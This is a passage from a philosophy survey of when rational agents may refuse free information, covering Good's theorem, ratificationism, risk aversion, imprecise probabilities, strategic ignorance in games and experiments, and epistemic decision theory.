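The causalist's refusal depends on how likely she thinks she is to look. If she were more than about 71% confident that she would look, her overall probability of heads would be above two-thirds, and she should look according to CDT. The table gives the causal value of each option at three probabilities of heads.

| | Look, then bet | Don't look, don't bet |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided (heads 50% likely) | −0.5 | 0 |
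| Supposing that she looks (heads 90% likely) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Supposing that she doesn't look (heads 10% likely) | −1.7 | 0 |

Some causalists think that she should judge an act on the supposition that she has decided on it. Let

U(b | a) = Σₖ P(K | a) u(b, K)

be the causal value of act *b* on the supposition that she does *a*. An act *a* is ratifiable if no alternative *b* has a value U(b | a) greater than U(a | a). Both options in the table are ratifiable, because each is the better one on the supposition that she chooses it.

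Principled ratificationism is the view that it is never rational to choose an act that is not ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, looking is always ratifiable when the choice is between looking and not looking. A person who holds this view is therefore always permitted to accept free information. The proof is Good's, with every probability now conditional on looking. If *b* is the act she would choose without looking, then

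U(look | look) = Σₑ P(e | look) maxₐ Σₖ P(K | look & e) u(a, K)

≥ Σₑ P(e | look) Σₖ P(K | look & e) u(b, K)

= Σₖ P(K | look) u(b, K)

= U(don't look | look).

The inequality holds for the same reason as in Good's proof. An evidentialist can't use this argument in Viewcomb, because she calculates the value of not looking using the probabilities she would have if she didn't look.

The proof assumes that she reasons step by step, that she trusts the beliefs she will have after looking, and that looking doesn't change the later payoffs. It also assumes that the acts available after looking are not themselves evidence about the states, which rules out Newcomb's problem. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz lists two further assumptions that the proof doesn't need, that looking is evidence about the states and that not looking is not. These can't both be true if she must do one or the other and gives looking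 any chance, because her overall probability for a state is an average of its probabilities given each option.

In some cases, a ratificationist must look. Suppose that heads is 60% likely if she looks and 50% likely if she doesn't, and that seeing the coin in the white box would leave her either 80% or 40% confident of heads, with equal probability. If she looks, she will bet only if she becomes 80% confident. Supposing she doesn't look, looking would have been worth about 0.08, while not looking and not betting is worth nothing, so not looking is not ratifiable.

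The conclusion also holds in Viewcomb, although the proof doesn't cover it. If a person supposes that she will take only the opaque box, without looking, she would get $1,000 more by looking and then taking both boxes. An evidentialist who allowed herself only ratifiable acts therefore could not pay to avoid looking.

The drawback is that sometimes no act is ratifiable. In a 2007 example by the philosopher Andy Egan, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one. But he thinks only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Whichever he supposes he will do, press it or not, the other looks better, so principled ratificationism forbids both. Yet most people think he should not press it.

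Weaker versions of the view avoid this result. Some require a ratifiable act only when one exists, and others treat ratifiability as a matter of degree. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether these versions always permit looking. Even principled ratificationism permits the participant in the table to refuse the information, since not looking is ratifiable there too.

### A clock with no numbers

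People can also have reason to refuse free information when their acts aren't evidence about anything. Ahmed and Salow borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a clock has one hand and an unmarked face. The hand may point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can tell where the hand points only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54.

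Before looking, she can buy a bet called ODD, which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand points to an odd number, or a similar bet called EVEN. She thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even and buys EVEN, which loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys ODD, which also loses. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 60 cents not to look.

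She can't infer the hand's exact position, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53, the only position that gives her this evidence. But for all she can tell, the hand is at 54 and her evidence is "53, 54 or 55". These two possible results overlap, so they can't both belong to a partition, and Good's proof doesn't apply.

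Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that people can always tell what their evidence is. They admit that this view is natural, but they think their description of the glance, which conflicts with it, is just as natural. They argue that if Good's theorem depends on how this dispute turns out, it is not the platitude it seems to be.

Another objection is that she can't act on a belief without knowing that she has it. The reply is an ancient story about a dog that comes to a fork with three paths, smells no trace of its quarry on two of them, and runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief without knowing that it has one.

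Even if a glance made her most confident of the middle position, she would still buy the losing bet at 60 cents as long as she gave each neighbouring position a probability of more than 30%. With suitably priced bets, the problem would arise whenever each of those probabilities was above 25%. Such probabilities would be reasonable for someone who had often guessed the hand's position at a glance, been right a third of the time, and never been off by more than one place.

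In another version, she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, long enough to identify the exact position, but she can't tell whether the look was long or short. If the number is odd, she becomes certain that it is odd. If it is even, she becomes 67% confident that it is odd. Her confidence in "odd" rises from 50% to an average of 83%, and she knows beforehand that it will rise whatever the clock shows. She will buy ODD in every case and lose 10 cents on average.

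This is an example of biased inquiry, which Salow's paper on fishing for compliments had argued was impossible. If it were possible, a person who wanted to think herself popular could arrange to get clearer evidence when she was popular than when she wasn't, and be sure of becoming more confident that she was popular without forgetting or misreading anything. Salow found this absurd and concluded that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what that evidence is. Someone who finds the description of the clock convincing could instead accept that biased inquiry is possible. The example goes further than the Switch Problem, where Sue could not expect to become more confident, on average, that the money was in either box.

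### Aversion to risk

Good also assumed that a rational person maximizes expected utility. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described choices many people make that violate this rule. A lottery picks one of 100 tickets at random, and a person chooses between gambles A and B, and separately between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
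| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. An expected utility maximizer cannot have both preferences, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair both gambles pay the same on those tickets.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits these preferences. It values an option by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose that the function squares the probability, and that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than B's 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 1, more than C's 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901.

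Now suppose this person has to choose between C and D, but can first find out whether the winning ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, C gives her ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. This is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will prefer it to the certain million. If it isn't, C and D both pay $1 million. Looking therefore gives her the same prospects as C. She prefers D, so she refuses to look. A person with Allais's preferences who would still choose the certain million after learning that the ticket was one of the first 11 also refuses to look, but when she is choosing between A and B.

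According to Neth, Buchak considers this a serious drawback of her theory. Ahmed and Salow are less sure that it counts against such theories. Inconclusive evidence may move a person's beliefs away from the truth, so getting it is a risk. Standard decision theory implies that the expected benefits always make up for this risk, but people who reject its treatment of risk have no reason to agree.

The standard theory also has odd consequences. Suppose someone is averse to risk only because she values each extra dollar less than the last. If she would always decline an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, she must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

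### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that weak evidence can make it rational to have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, ask what this means for free information. In their main example, 10 black and 10 white marbles are divided between two urns, X and Y, with 10 marbles in each, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in each urn. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from. A bettor can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

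Black has a 50% chance overall however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1. But if the bettor learns that the marble will come from urn X, her probability for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, because X may hold from zero to ten black marbles. The value of the bet then ranges from −1 to 3. The same happens if she learns that the marble will come from Y. Philosophers call this widening of probabilities dilation.

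Her decision now depends on her rule for choosing when values are imprecise. Under one such rule, gamma-maximin, she picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. After learning which urn it is, she would decline the bet, because its lowest value is −1. Learning is therefore worth 0 to her and not learning is worth 1, so she would give up almost 1 unit to avoid finding out.

Good's theorem implies that each precise probability in her range would favour learning if it alone guided her later decision, but the whole range will guide it. Bradley and Steele illustrate this by comparing her to a committee. Mrs. Black believes that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White believes that they are all in Y. Each would want to know the urn if deciding alone. But the committee will make the later decision, and if it follows gamma-maximin it won't bet on either urn. Both members know this,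 so they prefer not to learn which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the range. Once the bettor learns the urn, this rule lets her either bet or decline. She can't predict which she will do, so learning has no single value even for Mrs. Black. In the worst case, the committee declines the bet on X and accepts it on Y, for an average of −0.5 by her probabilities. In the best case it does the opposite, for an average of 1.5. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits it.

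They believe that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, so a rule that permits it is still a compromise. In this example, paying a fee and then betting is worth 1 minus the fee, and learning is better under every probability only if the fee is more than 1.5. The rule therefore permits the bettor to pay up to 1.5 to stay ignorant, which is more than the bet is worth to her.

### Doubtful updating and infinitely many results

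A person who maximizes expected utility with precise probabilities may still refuse free information if she isn't certain that she will update correctly. In an example from Neth, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She may bet on either side for the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or decline to bet. She would decline now. But she thinks there is a small chance, ε, that seeing the first toss would make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second would land the other way. She would then take a bet that is worth −50 cents by her present probabilities. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, however small ε is.

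The first toss is irrelevant in that example, but it matters in Neth's second one. The coin now has an unknown bias, so after one toss Ann should be two-thirds confident that the next will land the same way. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she will make the modest bet, which then has an expected value of 33 cents. If she becomes more than 90% confident, she will make the reckless one, which has an expected value of −$2 by the correct probabilities. She should refuse to see the first toss if she thinks the chance that she will become this overconfident is more than one in seven.

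Ann's doubts can be reasonable even if she never makes these mistakes, just as a runner can plan to finish a race without being certain that she will. Neth thinks such doubts may explain why teachers grade papers without seeing the students' names, and why investors avoid checking their portfolios every day. Both suspect they would give too much weight to what they found out.

Neth also cites work by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld on people whose probabilities are only finitely additive. Most mathematicians assume that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A few theorists require this only of finite lists, so they can describe a lottery over all the positive integers in which every number has probability zero, although some number is certain to win.

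Suppose that a number is chosen in one of two ways, depending on a fair coin toss. After heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. After tails, it comes from the infinite lottery. Every number has a positive probability after heads and zero probability after tails, so a person who sees any number will become certain that the coin landed heads. Suppose she can look at the number before deciding whether to take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. She would accept the bet after seeing any number, but before seeing one she values it at −50 cents, so she refuses to look. Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the probability of tails is the sum, over all the numbers, of the probability of getting tails and that number. Each of those probabilities is zero, but the probability of tails is 1/2.

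### What can a refusal prove against evidentialism?

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld say that standard Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive prior is the only theory they know of that never requires or permits anyone to pay to avoid free information. This could be used as an argument against every alternative, including EDT, but Neth objects that the standard theory loses this advantage when people doubt their own updating, as Ann does. Good's theorem also doesn't establish what a theory should recommend when acts are evidence about the states.

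A critic of EDT might answer that some refusals are excusable. Ann fears she will reason badly, and the person facing the clock can't tell exactly what she has learned. The evidentialist in Viewcomb has neither excuse, since she expects to see clearly and update correctly. But the causalist in Finkelstein's experiment has no excuse either. She expects to update correctly and follow CDT, and she knows that 90% of the people who look would win the bet. If an inexcusable refusal refutes a theory, it refutes CDT as well as EDT.

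Causal decision theory also refuses free information in at least one case where EDT accepts it. When Finkelstein offers a look, the evidentialist accepts and gains 0.7 on average, while the causalist refuses and gains nothing. A causalist will reply that Finkelstein rewards people who look, just as Newcomb's predictor rewards people who take one box. But this reply relies on her view of which probabilities matter to a decision, and the evidentialist can rely on her own view to defend refusing to look in Viewcomb.

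A critic who uses a refusal against EDT therefore needs a further premise about why the refusal is a fault. Wells argues that refusing in Newcomb Coin Toss leaves the evidentialist poorer than a causalist who had the same opportunities, which Ahmed disputes. In Torture, Isaacs and Levinstein rely on a different premise, that it is irrational to pay to rig a signal when no later choice depends on it.

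## When does it pay to be known to be ignorant?

A person may also turn down free information because of how others will respond to what she knows. Wheeler cites George Akerlof's 1970 study of the market for used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,000 to its owner. If nobody can tell them apart, buyers will pay up to $6,000 and owners will accept anything above $4,500, so they can trade. But if buyers know that owners can tell, they will expect an offer of $6,000 to attract only bad cars. They will then pay no more than $2,000, and owners of good cars won't sell. Warranties are one remedy, and Wheeler points out that making sellers as ignorant as buyers would be another.

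### Osborne's game

Wheeler also describes a game from a 2003 book by Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B, and at the same time player 2 chooses L, M or R. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's, and ε is a number between 0 and one half.

| Player 2's choice | T in state 1 | B in state 1 | T in state 2 | B in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
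| L | 1, 2ε | 2, 2 | 1, 2ε | 2, 2 |
| M | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3ε | 0, 3 |
| R | 1, 3ε | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If player 1 chooses B, L gives player 2 a payoff of 2, while M and R each give her 1.5 on average. If he chooses T, L gives her 2ε, while M and R each give her 1.5ε on average. She therefore chooses L whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he chooses B, and each of them gets 2.

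Suppose that player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows that she has. Whatever he does, her best choice is R in state 1 and M in state 2. B would give him 0 against either, so he chooses T, which always gives him 1. She gets 3ε, which is less than 1.5, and both of them do worse than if she had not known the state.

Savage said that a person is free to ignore an observation, but that freedom does not help player 2. If she learned the state, she could still choose L, but player 1 has no reason to expect her to, because she would do better with R or M.

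Her payoff depends on what she knows and on what player 1 thinks she knows.

| | He thinks she is ignorant | He thinks she knows |
|---|---|---|
| She is ignorant | 2 | 2ε |
| She knows | 3 | 3ε |

Learning the state in secret would raise her payoff from 2 to 3. Knowing the state helps her in both columns, and she is worse off only when player 1 believes she knows it.

Promising not to look would not be enough if she could still look without his noticing, because she would gain by looking whatever he chose. He would therefore expect her to look, and would choose T unless he thought the chance that she had looked was less than one half. So the mere opportunity to look in secret can hurt her, and she would do better if he could see that she had no way of finding out.

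Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that examples like this compare two different games. When player 2 learns the state openly, player 1's information changes too, because he now knows that she is informed. Neyman places both situations within one larger game and studies its equilibria, where each player's strategy is best given the others'. He shows that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if her information improves and nobody else's changes.

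### Negotiators nobody can reach

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) explains why a negotiator may want to be unreachable. He imagines a culture in which everyone treats an offer as final if it comes with the words "cross my heart". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a final offer of $16,000. The seller would like to make a final demand of $19,000 before the buyer makes that offer. But if he knows that no message can reach the buyer, he knows that his demand could not stop the offer. If both commit themselves, there will be no sale, so it is up to the seller not to commit himself.

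A person who can't be reached is also harder to threaten. Schelling notes that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't communicate with the victim's friends or relatives. He suggests a law confining all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he isn't confident it would be practical. But the potential target must be out of reach before the other side commits itself to the threat, not just when the messenger arrives.

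### News that comes before the insurance

Information can also do harm by arriving before people have agreed to share a risk. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry one, and her neighbour the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree to split their harvests equally, each is sure of 50 sacks. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they sign, the farmer who will have a crop won't agree to share it.

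If each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, the agreement gives each of them 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.07. If the forecaster announces early, each has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which has an expected utility of 5. A certain 25 sacks would also have a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed.

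Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that people who dislike risk would pay an outsider not to reveal such news before they traded. News that arrives after they trade does no such harm. Early news may also help people decide what to produce. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in a model where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but leaves them with less risk to trade. It identifies conditions under which society is better off without the information, even if the information is free and precise.

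As in Osborne's game, it matters whether the knowledge is secret. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, everyone is due to receive 200 units of corn in one possible future and 80 in another. If only one trader learns that the first will occur, she can sell her claim to the 80 units, which she knows is worthless, and use the money to buy a claim to about 133 more units in the first. If everyone hears the news at once, prices adjust and nobody gains.

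### When can't information hurt a player?

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that in almost any game, some small change that gives a player more information would lower her payoff, unless the possible changes are restricted. For example, in games that favour whoever moves first, seeing the first move hurts the second player.

Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, note that more information cannot hurt a player in such a game. Her equilibrium payoff there is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. With more information she can still follow any strategy she could before, so the guarantee cannot fall.

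In Osborne's game, too, learning the state increases what player 2 can guarantee herself, from 2ε to 3ε. But when both players were ignorant she got 2, well above her guarantee, because player 1 also gained by choosing B. Information hurt her because it removed his reason to choose B. Information can't hurt a team whose members all have the same payoff, provided they coordinate on the best joint plan, because any plan they had before is still available.

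### Keeping facts from one's later self

A person can be in a similar position toward her own later self. Suppose a woman can have a rich meal tomorrow that would give her 4 units of pleasure and later damage her health. The damage will be either 6 or 12 units, with equal probability, and she can find out today which it is. Today she counts the pleasure and the damage in full, so she would rather skip the meal in either case. But she knows that when the food is in front of her, she will count later damage at only half its value.

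If she does not find out, tomorrow she will expect damage of 9, count it as 4.5, and refuse the meal. If she finds out the damage is 12, she will count it as 6 and again refuse. But if she finds out it is 6, she will count it as 3 and eat. Eating is then a loss of 2 by her present standards, so finding out leaves her 1 unit worse off on average.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study this kind of conflict in a model where a person can keep learning about the harm for free. If she can't commit to future choices, she may stop learning before she knows all the facts. All her successive selves are then better off than if she had learned everything.

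People also use ignorance to indulge themselves. In an experiment reported in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. Ignorance benefited them during the meal but harmed them later.

### Choosing not to know how others will fare

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published the best-known experiment on ignorance as an excuse for selfishness. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes it. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Some knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, and that taking $5 would give that person $5. For others, the second person's payoffs were hidden and might be the other way round, but they could click a button to see them. Of those who could click, 44% chose without clicking. Among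 participants who knew all the payoffs from the start, 74% chose the fairer option, but when participants could remain ignorant, only 47% both found out the payoffs and chose it.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. Grossman and Hua stress how much the setting matters. Across 14 studies, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, this share fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when seeing them was the default.

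It does not seem to matter much whether anyone is watching. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind experiment designed so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. If participants wanted an excuse, they may have wanted it for their own benefit.

But some participants may not have been looking for an excuse. A participant who doesn't know the other person's payoffs has no reason to take $5 over $6, so she will make the selfish choice of $6 even if she skipped the button through inattention. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested other explanations by varying who could gain.

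| Decision | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Divide money between oneself and a charity | 22.5% |
| Divide money between two charities, trading fairness against the total given | 20.4% |
| Choose how much one charity gets, with another's share fixed | 13.5% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, although participants had no money of their own at stake in the second. Some people may dislike making trade-offs, and the last row suggests that others were not paying attention. Still, 17% of participants gave generously when fully informed but chose selfishly when they could stay ignorant, as one would expect if they wanted an excuse.

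None of this shows that people reason like evidentialists. Clicking the button neither changes what the other person will get nor gives any evidence about it. If the answer would make a participant feel guilty, or obliged to give up a dollar, looking causes the outcome she wants to avoid.

### Does looking cause the harm or only indicate it?

A refusal to look is ordinary if looking helps to cause a loss, and evidential if looking is only a sign of one. To tell which it is, we can imagine a causalist who expects to make the same later choices as the person who refuses, but who gives the same probabilities to everything she can't influence whether or not she looks. The refusal is ordinary if she would also refuse, and evidential if she wouldn't.

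| Case | Would looking in secret avoid the loss? | Would openly fixing the later choice avoid it? | Effect of looking, as the causalist counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne's game | Yes | Yes, by committing to L | Falls from 2 to 3ε |
| The two farmers | Yes, for one who learns alone | Yes, by signing first | Falls from 7.07 to 5 |
| The rich meal | No | Yes | Loses 1 |
| Viewcomb, the Newcomb problem with an optional look | No | Yes | Gains $1,000 |

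Secrecy helps when the danger comes from other people's reactions, but it doesn't distinguish the meal from Viewcomb. Commitment would help in all four cases. Only the last column sets Viewcomb apart. In Viewcomb, looking makes the evidentialist take both boxes, but it can't make the opaque box empty.

The test's answer is less obvious for Newcomb Coin Toss, in which an evidentialist who looks at the light then pays $3,000 for a box she could have had for free. Looking causes that loss, and Weatherson pointed out that a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist would also pay not to look. Refusing to look is therefore ordinary self-control, and only the purchase it prevents depends on evidential reasoning.

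### A predictor who reads policies

The test is hardest to apply when others respond to a person's policy, her settled way of choosing. Suppose that in Osborne's game player 1 can't see whether player 2 looks, but has studied her and can predict it with 90% reliability. He chooses before she decides whether to look, playing B if he expects her to stay ignorant and T if he expects her to look.

Osborne's game has become a version of Newcomb's problem. Let ε be 0.1. An evidentialist values staying ignorant at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82 and looking at 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.57, so she refuses to look. A causalist reasons that player 1 has already chosen. If he chose B, looking gets her 3 instead of 2, and if he chose T, 0.3 instead of 0.2, so she looks.

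Whether looking causes the loss now depends on whether player 2 takes herself to be choosing a single act or a policy. The act of looking comes too late to affect player 1's choice, so it only indicates the loss. But player 1 studied her policy before he chose, and the same policy now leads her to look or not, so a policy of looking causes the loss.

Before player 1 studies her, even a causalist would want to become someone who won't look, because this would cause him to choose B. Once he has chosen, a causalist sees no reason to refuse to look. In real life it is often unclear whether it is too late to influence his choice. If they will play again and he will find out whether she looked, looking today may affect his next choice, so a causalist may still have reason to refuse.

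Player 2 would do best if player 1 expected her to stay ignorant and she then looked. But the better he is at reading her policy, the less likely this is. Schelling made a similar point about threats, observing that real ignorance or obstinacy may work better than a pretence because it is more convincing.

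## Does gathering evidence make beliefs more accurate?

Someone may want information just to be right, whether or not she has anything to decide. Epistemic decision theory applies decision theory to this aim. It treats a person's possible credences, or degrees of confidence, as options and values them by how close they are to the truth.

The most popular measure of closeness is the Brier score. If a person has credence *x* in a claim, her error is (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. For several claims, the errors are added or averaged. Suppose her probability for the claim is *p*. She then expects a credence of *x* to have an error of

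p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that each probability expects itself to score better than any other. Measuring error by plain distance from the truth does not have this property. A person who is 65% confident would expect an average distance of 0.455 if she kept her credence and 0.35 if she became certain, so she would have a reason to become certain without learning anything.

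### Good's proof with credences in place of acts

The philosopher Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that free evidence never lowers expected accuracy. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace in 2006, and Wayne Myrvold in 2012, developed related arguments. The proof is Good's, with credences in the role of acts and accuracy in the role of utility. Let s(q, K) be the accuracy of credences *q* in state *K*, and let Pₑ be the credences the person will have after seeing *e*. If she does not look, she keeps P, and her expected accuracy is

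Σₑ P(e) Σₖ P(K | e) s(P, K).

If she looks, it is

Σₑ P(e) Σₖ P(K | e) s(Pₑ, K).

Because the score is strictly proper, Pₑ has the highest expected score by the probabilities she will have after seeing *e*, so the second expression is at least as large for every result. It is strictly larger for any possible result that would change her credences. In the practical version of the theorem, by contrast, information has value only if it could change her choice.

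Suppose a fair coin has landed and an agent can hear a report of the result that is right 80% of the time. Without the report, her credence in heads is 50% and her squared error is 0.25 however the coin landed. With the report, she will be 80% confident in the reported side. Her squared error will be 0.04 if the report is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, which averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The reduction of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the amount by which the report changes her credence. With the Brier score, the expected reduction in error always equals the average squared change in credence.

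This version still relies on Good's other assumptions. Someone who glances at the unmarked clock becomes 67% confident in whichever of "odd" and "even" is false, so her error rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

### Risk aversion again

Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion allows people to refuse useful information. She suggested that such a refusal might be an epistemic failing even when it is practically rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that her theory does not allow this compromise. They could not simply reuse Allais's lotteries, because the prizes in those lotteries can be set at will, whereas the levels of accuracy a person can achieve are determined by her credences after looking at the evidence.

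Campbell-Moore and Salow first need a different score. The risk-averse person discussed above squares the probability of each improvement over the worst outcome. If she is 65% confident of a claim and uses the Brier score, she will prefer a credence of 50% to her own, because its error is the same whether the claim is true or false. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore divide the squared error of a credence *x* by *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. By this measure, she rates her own credence as the best.

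Now suppose that a free piece of evidence is equally likely to raise her credence to 70% or lower it to 60%.

| Claim and evidence | Probability | Error if she looks | Error if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, evidence for it | 15% | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| False, evidence against it | 20% | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| True, evidence against it | 30% | 0.267 | 0.188 |
| True, evidence for it | 35% | 0.129 | 0.188 |

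Counting errors as negative utilities, she values not looking at −0.65 + 0.65² × 0.462 = −0.455. She values looking at

−0.7 + 0.85² × 0.1 + 0.65² × 0.333 + 0.35² × 0.138 = −0.470.

She would therefore rather not look, even if she cares only about accuracy. There is a 45% chance that the evidence will move her away from the truth, and looking makes the worst outcome worse. A risk-neutral person who measures accuracy with the Brier score would look, although she would expect her error to fall only from 0.2275 to 0.225.

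Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that examples like this exist for every smooth risk-averse weighting of probabilities, and that all suitable scores agree in each example. The evidence must be weak, meaning that every credence it might produce is close to the present one, and the present credence must not be 50%. Such cases need not be rare, since much everyday evidence is weak. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether the result counts against risk aversion or shows that avoiding evidence can be epistemically respectable. On one view they discuss, an inquiry is permissible if it is best by at least one reasonable attitude to risk. Gathering evidence would then always be permissible, because risk neutrality is a reasonable attitude, but not always required.

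### Beliefs that change the facts

In 2013 Greaves published several cases in which the facts depend on what the person believes about them, unlike in the cases discussed so far. Konek and Levinstein discuss three of these cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

Alice is up for promotion, but her boss dislikes confident people, so if her credence that she will be promoted is *x*, her chance of promotion is 1 − *x*. Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *y*, each has a chance of 1 − *y*/2 of coming out to play.

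If Emily believes what she sees, *y* is 1 and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 50% about each, with an expected error of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she makes an error of 1 about that child. But the other ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total error is only 1. For any *y*, with the matching credence of 1 − *y*/2 about each of the ten, the expected total is

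(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

This rises steadily as *y* goes from 0 to 1, so Emily does best by completely denying what she sees. This result requires more than four children in the summerhouse. With exactly four, every value of *y* gives a total of 1, and with fewer, honesty would be best.

On both the evidential and causal versions of epistemic decision theory, she should take the bribe. The evidential version evaluates credences *q* by their expected score conditional on adopting them, Σₖ P(K | adopting q) s(q, K). The causal version evaluates them by how accurate adopting *q* would make her, given her present probabilities about what depends on her beliefs. The two methods give the same figures because the imps respond to her beliefs. On both versions, Bob should be certain, either that he will succeed or that he will fail, and Alice's credence should be 50%.

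The evidential and causal versions disagree if we suppose that an infallible predictor foresaw Emily's credence an hour ago, and that the ten children's chances of going outside depended on this prediction just as they previously depended on her credence. Her credence now indicates where they are but has no influence on them. An evidentialist still expects an error of 1 if she denies that there is a child in front of her and 2.5 if she believes it, so she denies it. A causalist who expects to believe her eyes gives each of the ten a 50% chance of being outside, whatever she goes on to believe. For her, the expected error from the denial is 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others, or 6 in total, so she prefers to believe her eyes. Causal epistemic decision theory therefore rejects the bribe when it depends on a prediction, but accepts the imps' original offer, in which her credence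 influences what the children do.

Most people think it would be irrational for Emily to deny that the child is there in either version, and anyone who holds that accuracy is the goal of belief has to explain why.

### Should a belief get credit for its effects?

Konek and Levinstein answer that an act is good if it changes the world in a desirable way, whereas a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. So adopting the false belief may be a good act for someone who wants only accuracy, but it puts Emily in an irrational state of mind. Once she has taken the bribe, she can describe credences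 that fit the world better than hers, because they match hers about the ten children but also acknowledge the child she can see.

| Case | Best credence, counting its effects | Rational credence, according to Konek and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Bob's leap | 0% or 100% | Any |
| Emily and the visible child | 0% | 100% |

Konek and Levinstein's verdict on Emily needs an extra assumption. After taking the bribe she is certain that there is no child in front of her, so by her own credences she has made no error. They therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the objective chances her evidence supports, even where her credences disagree with them. They concede that this rule is not fully general, because someone could devise a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

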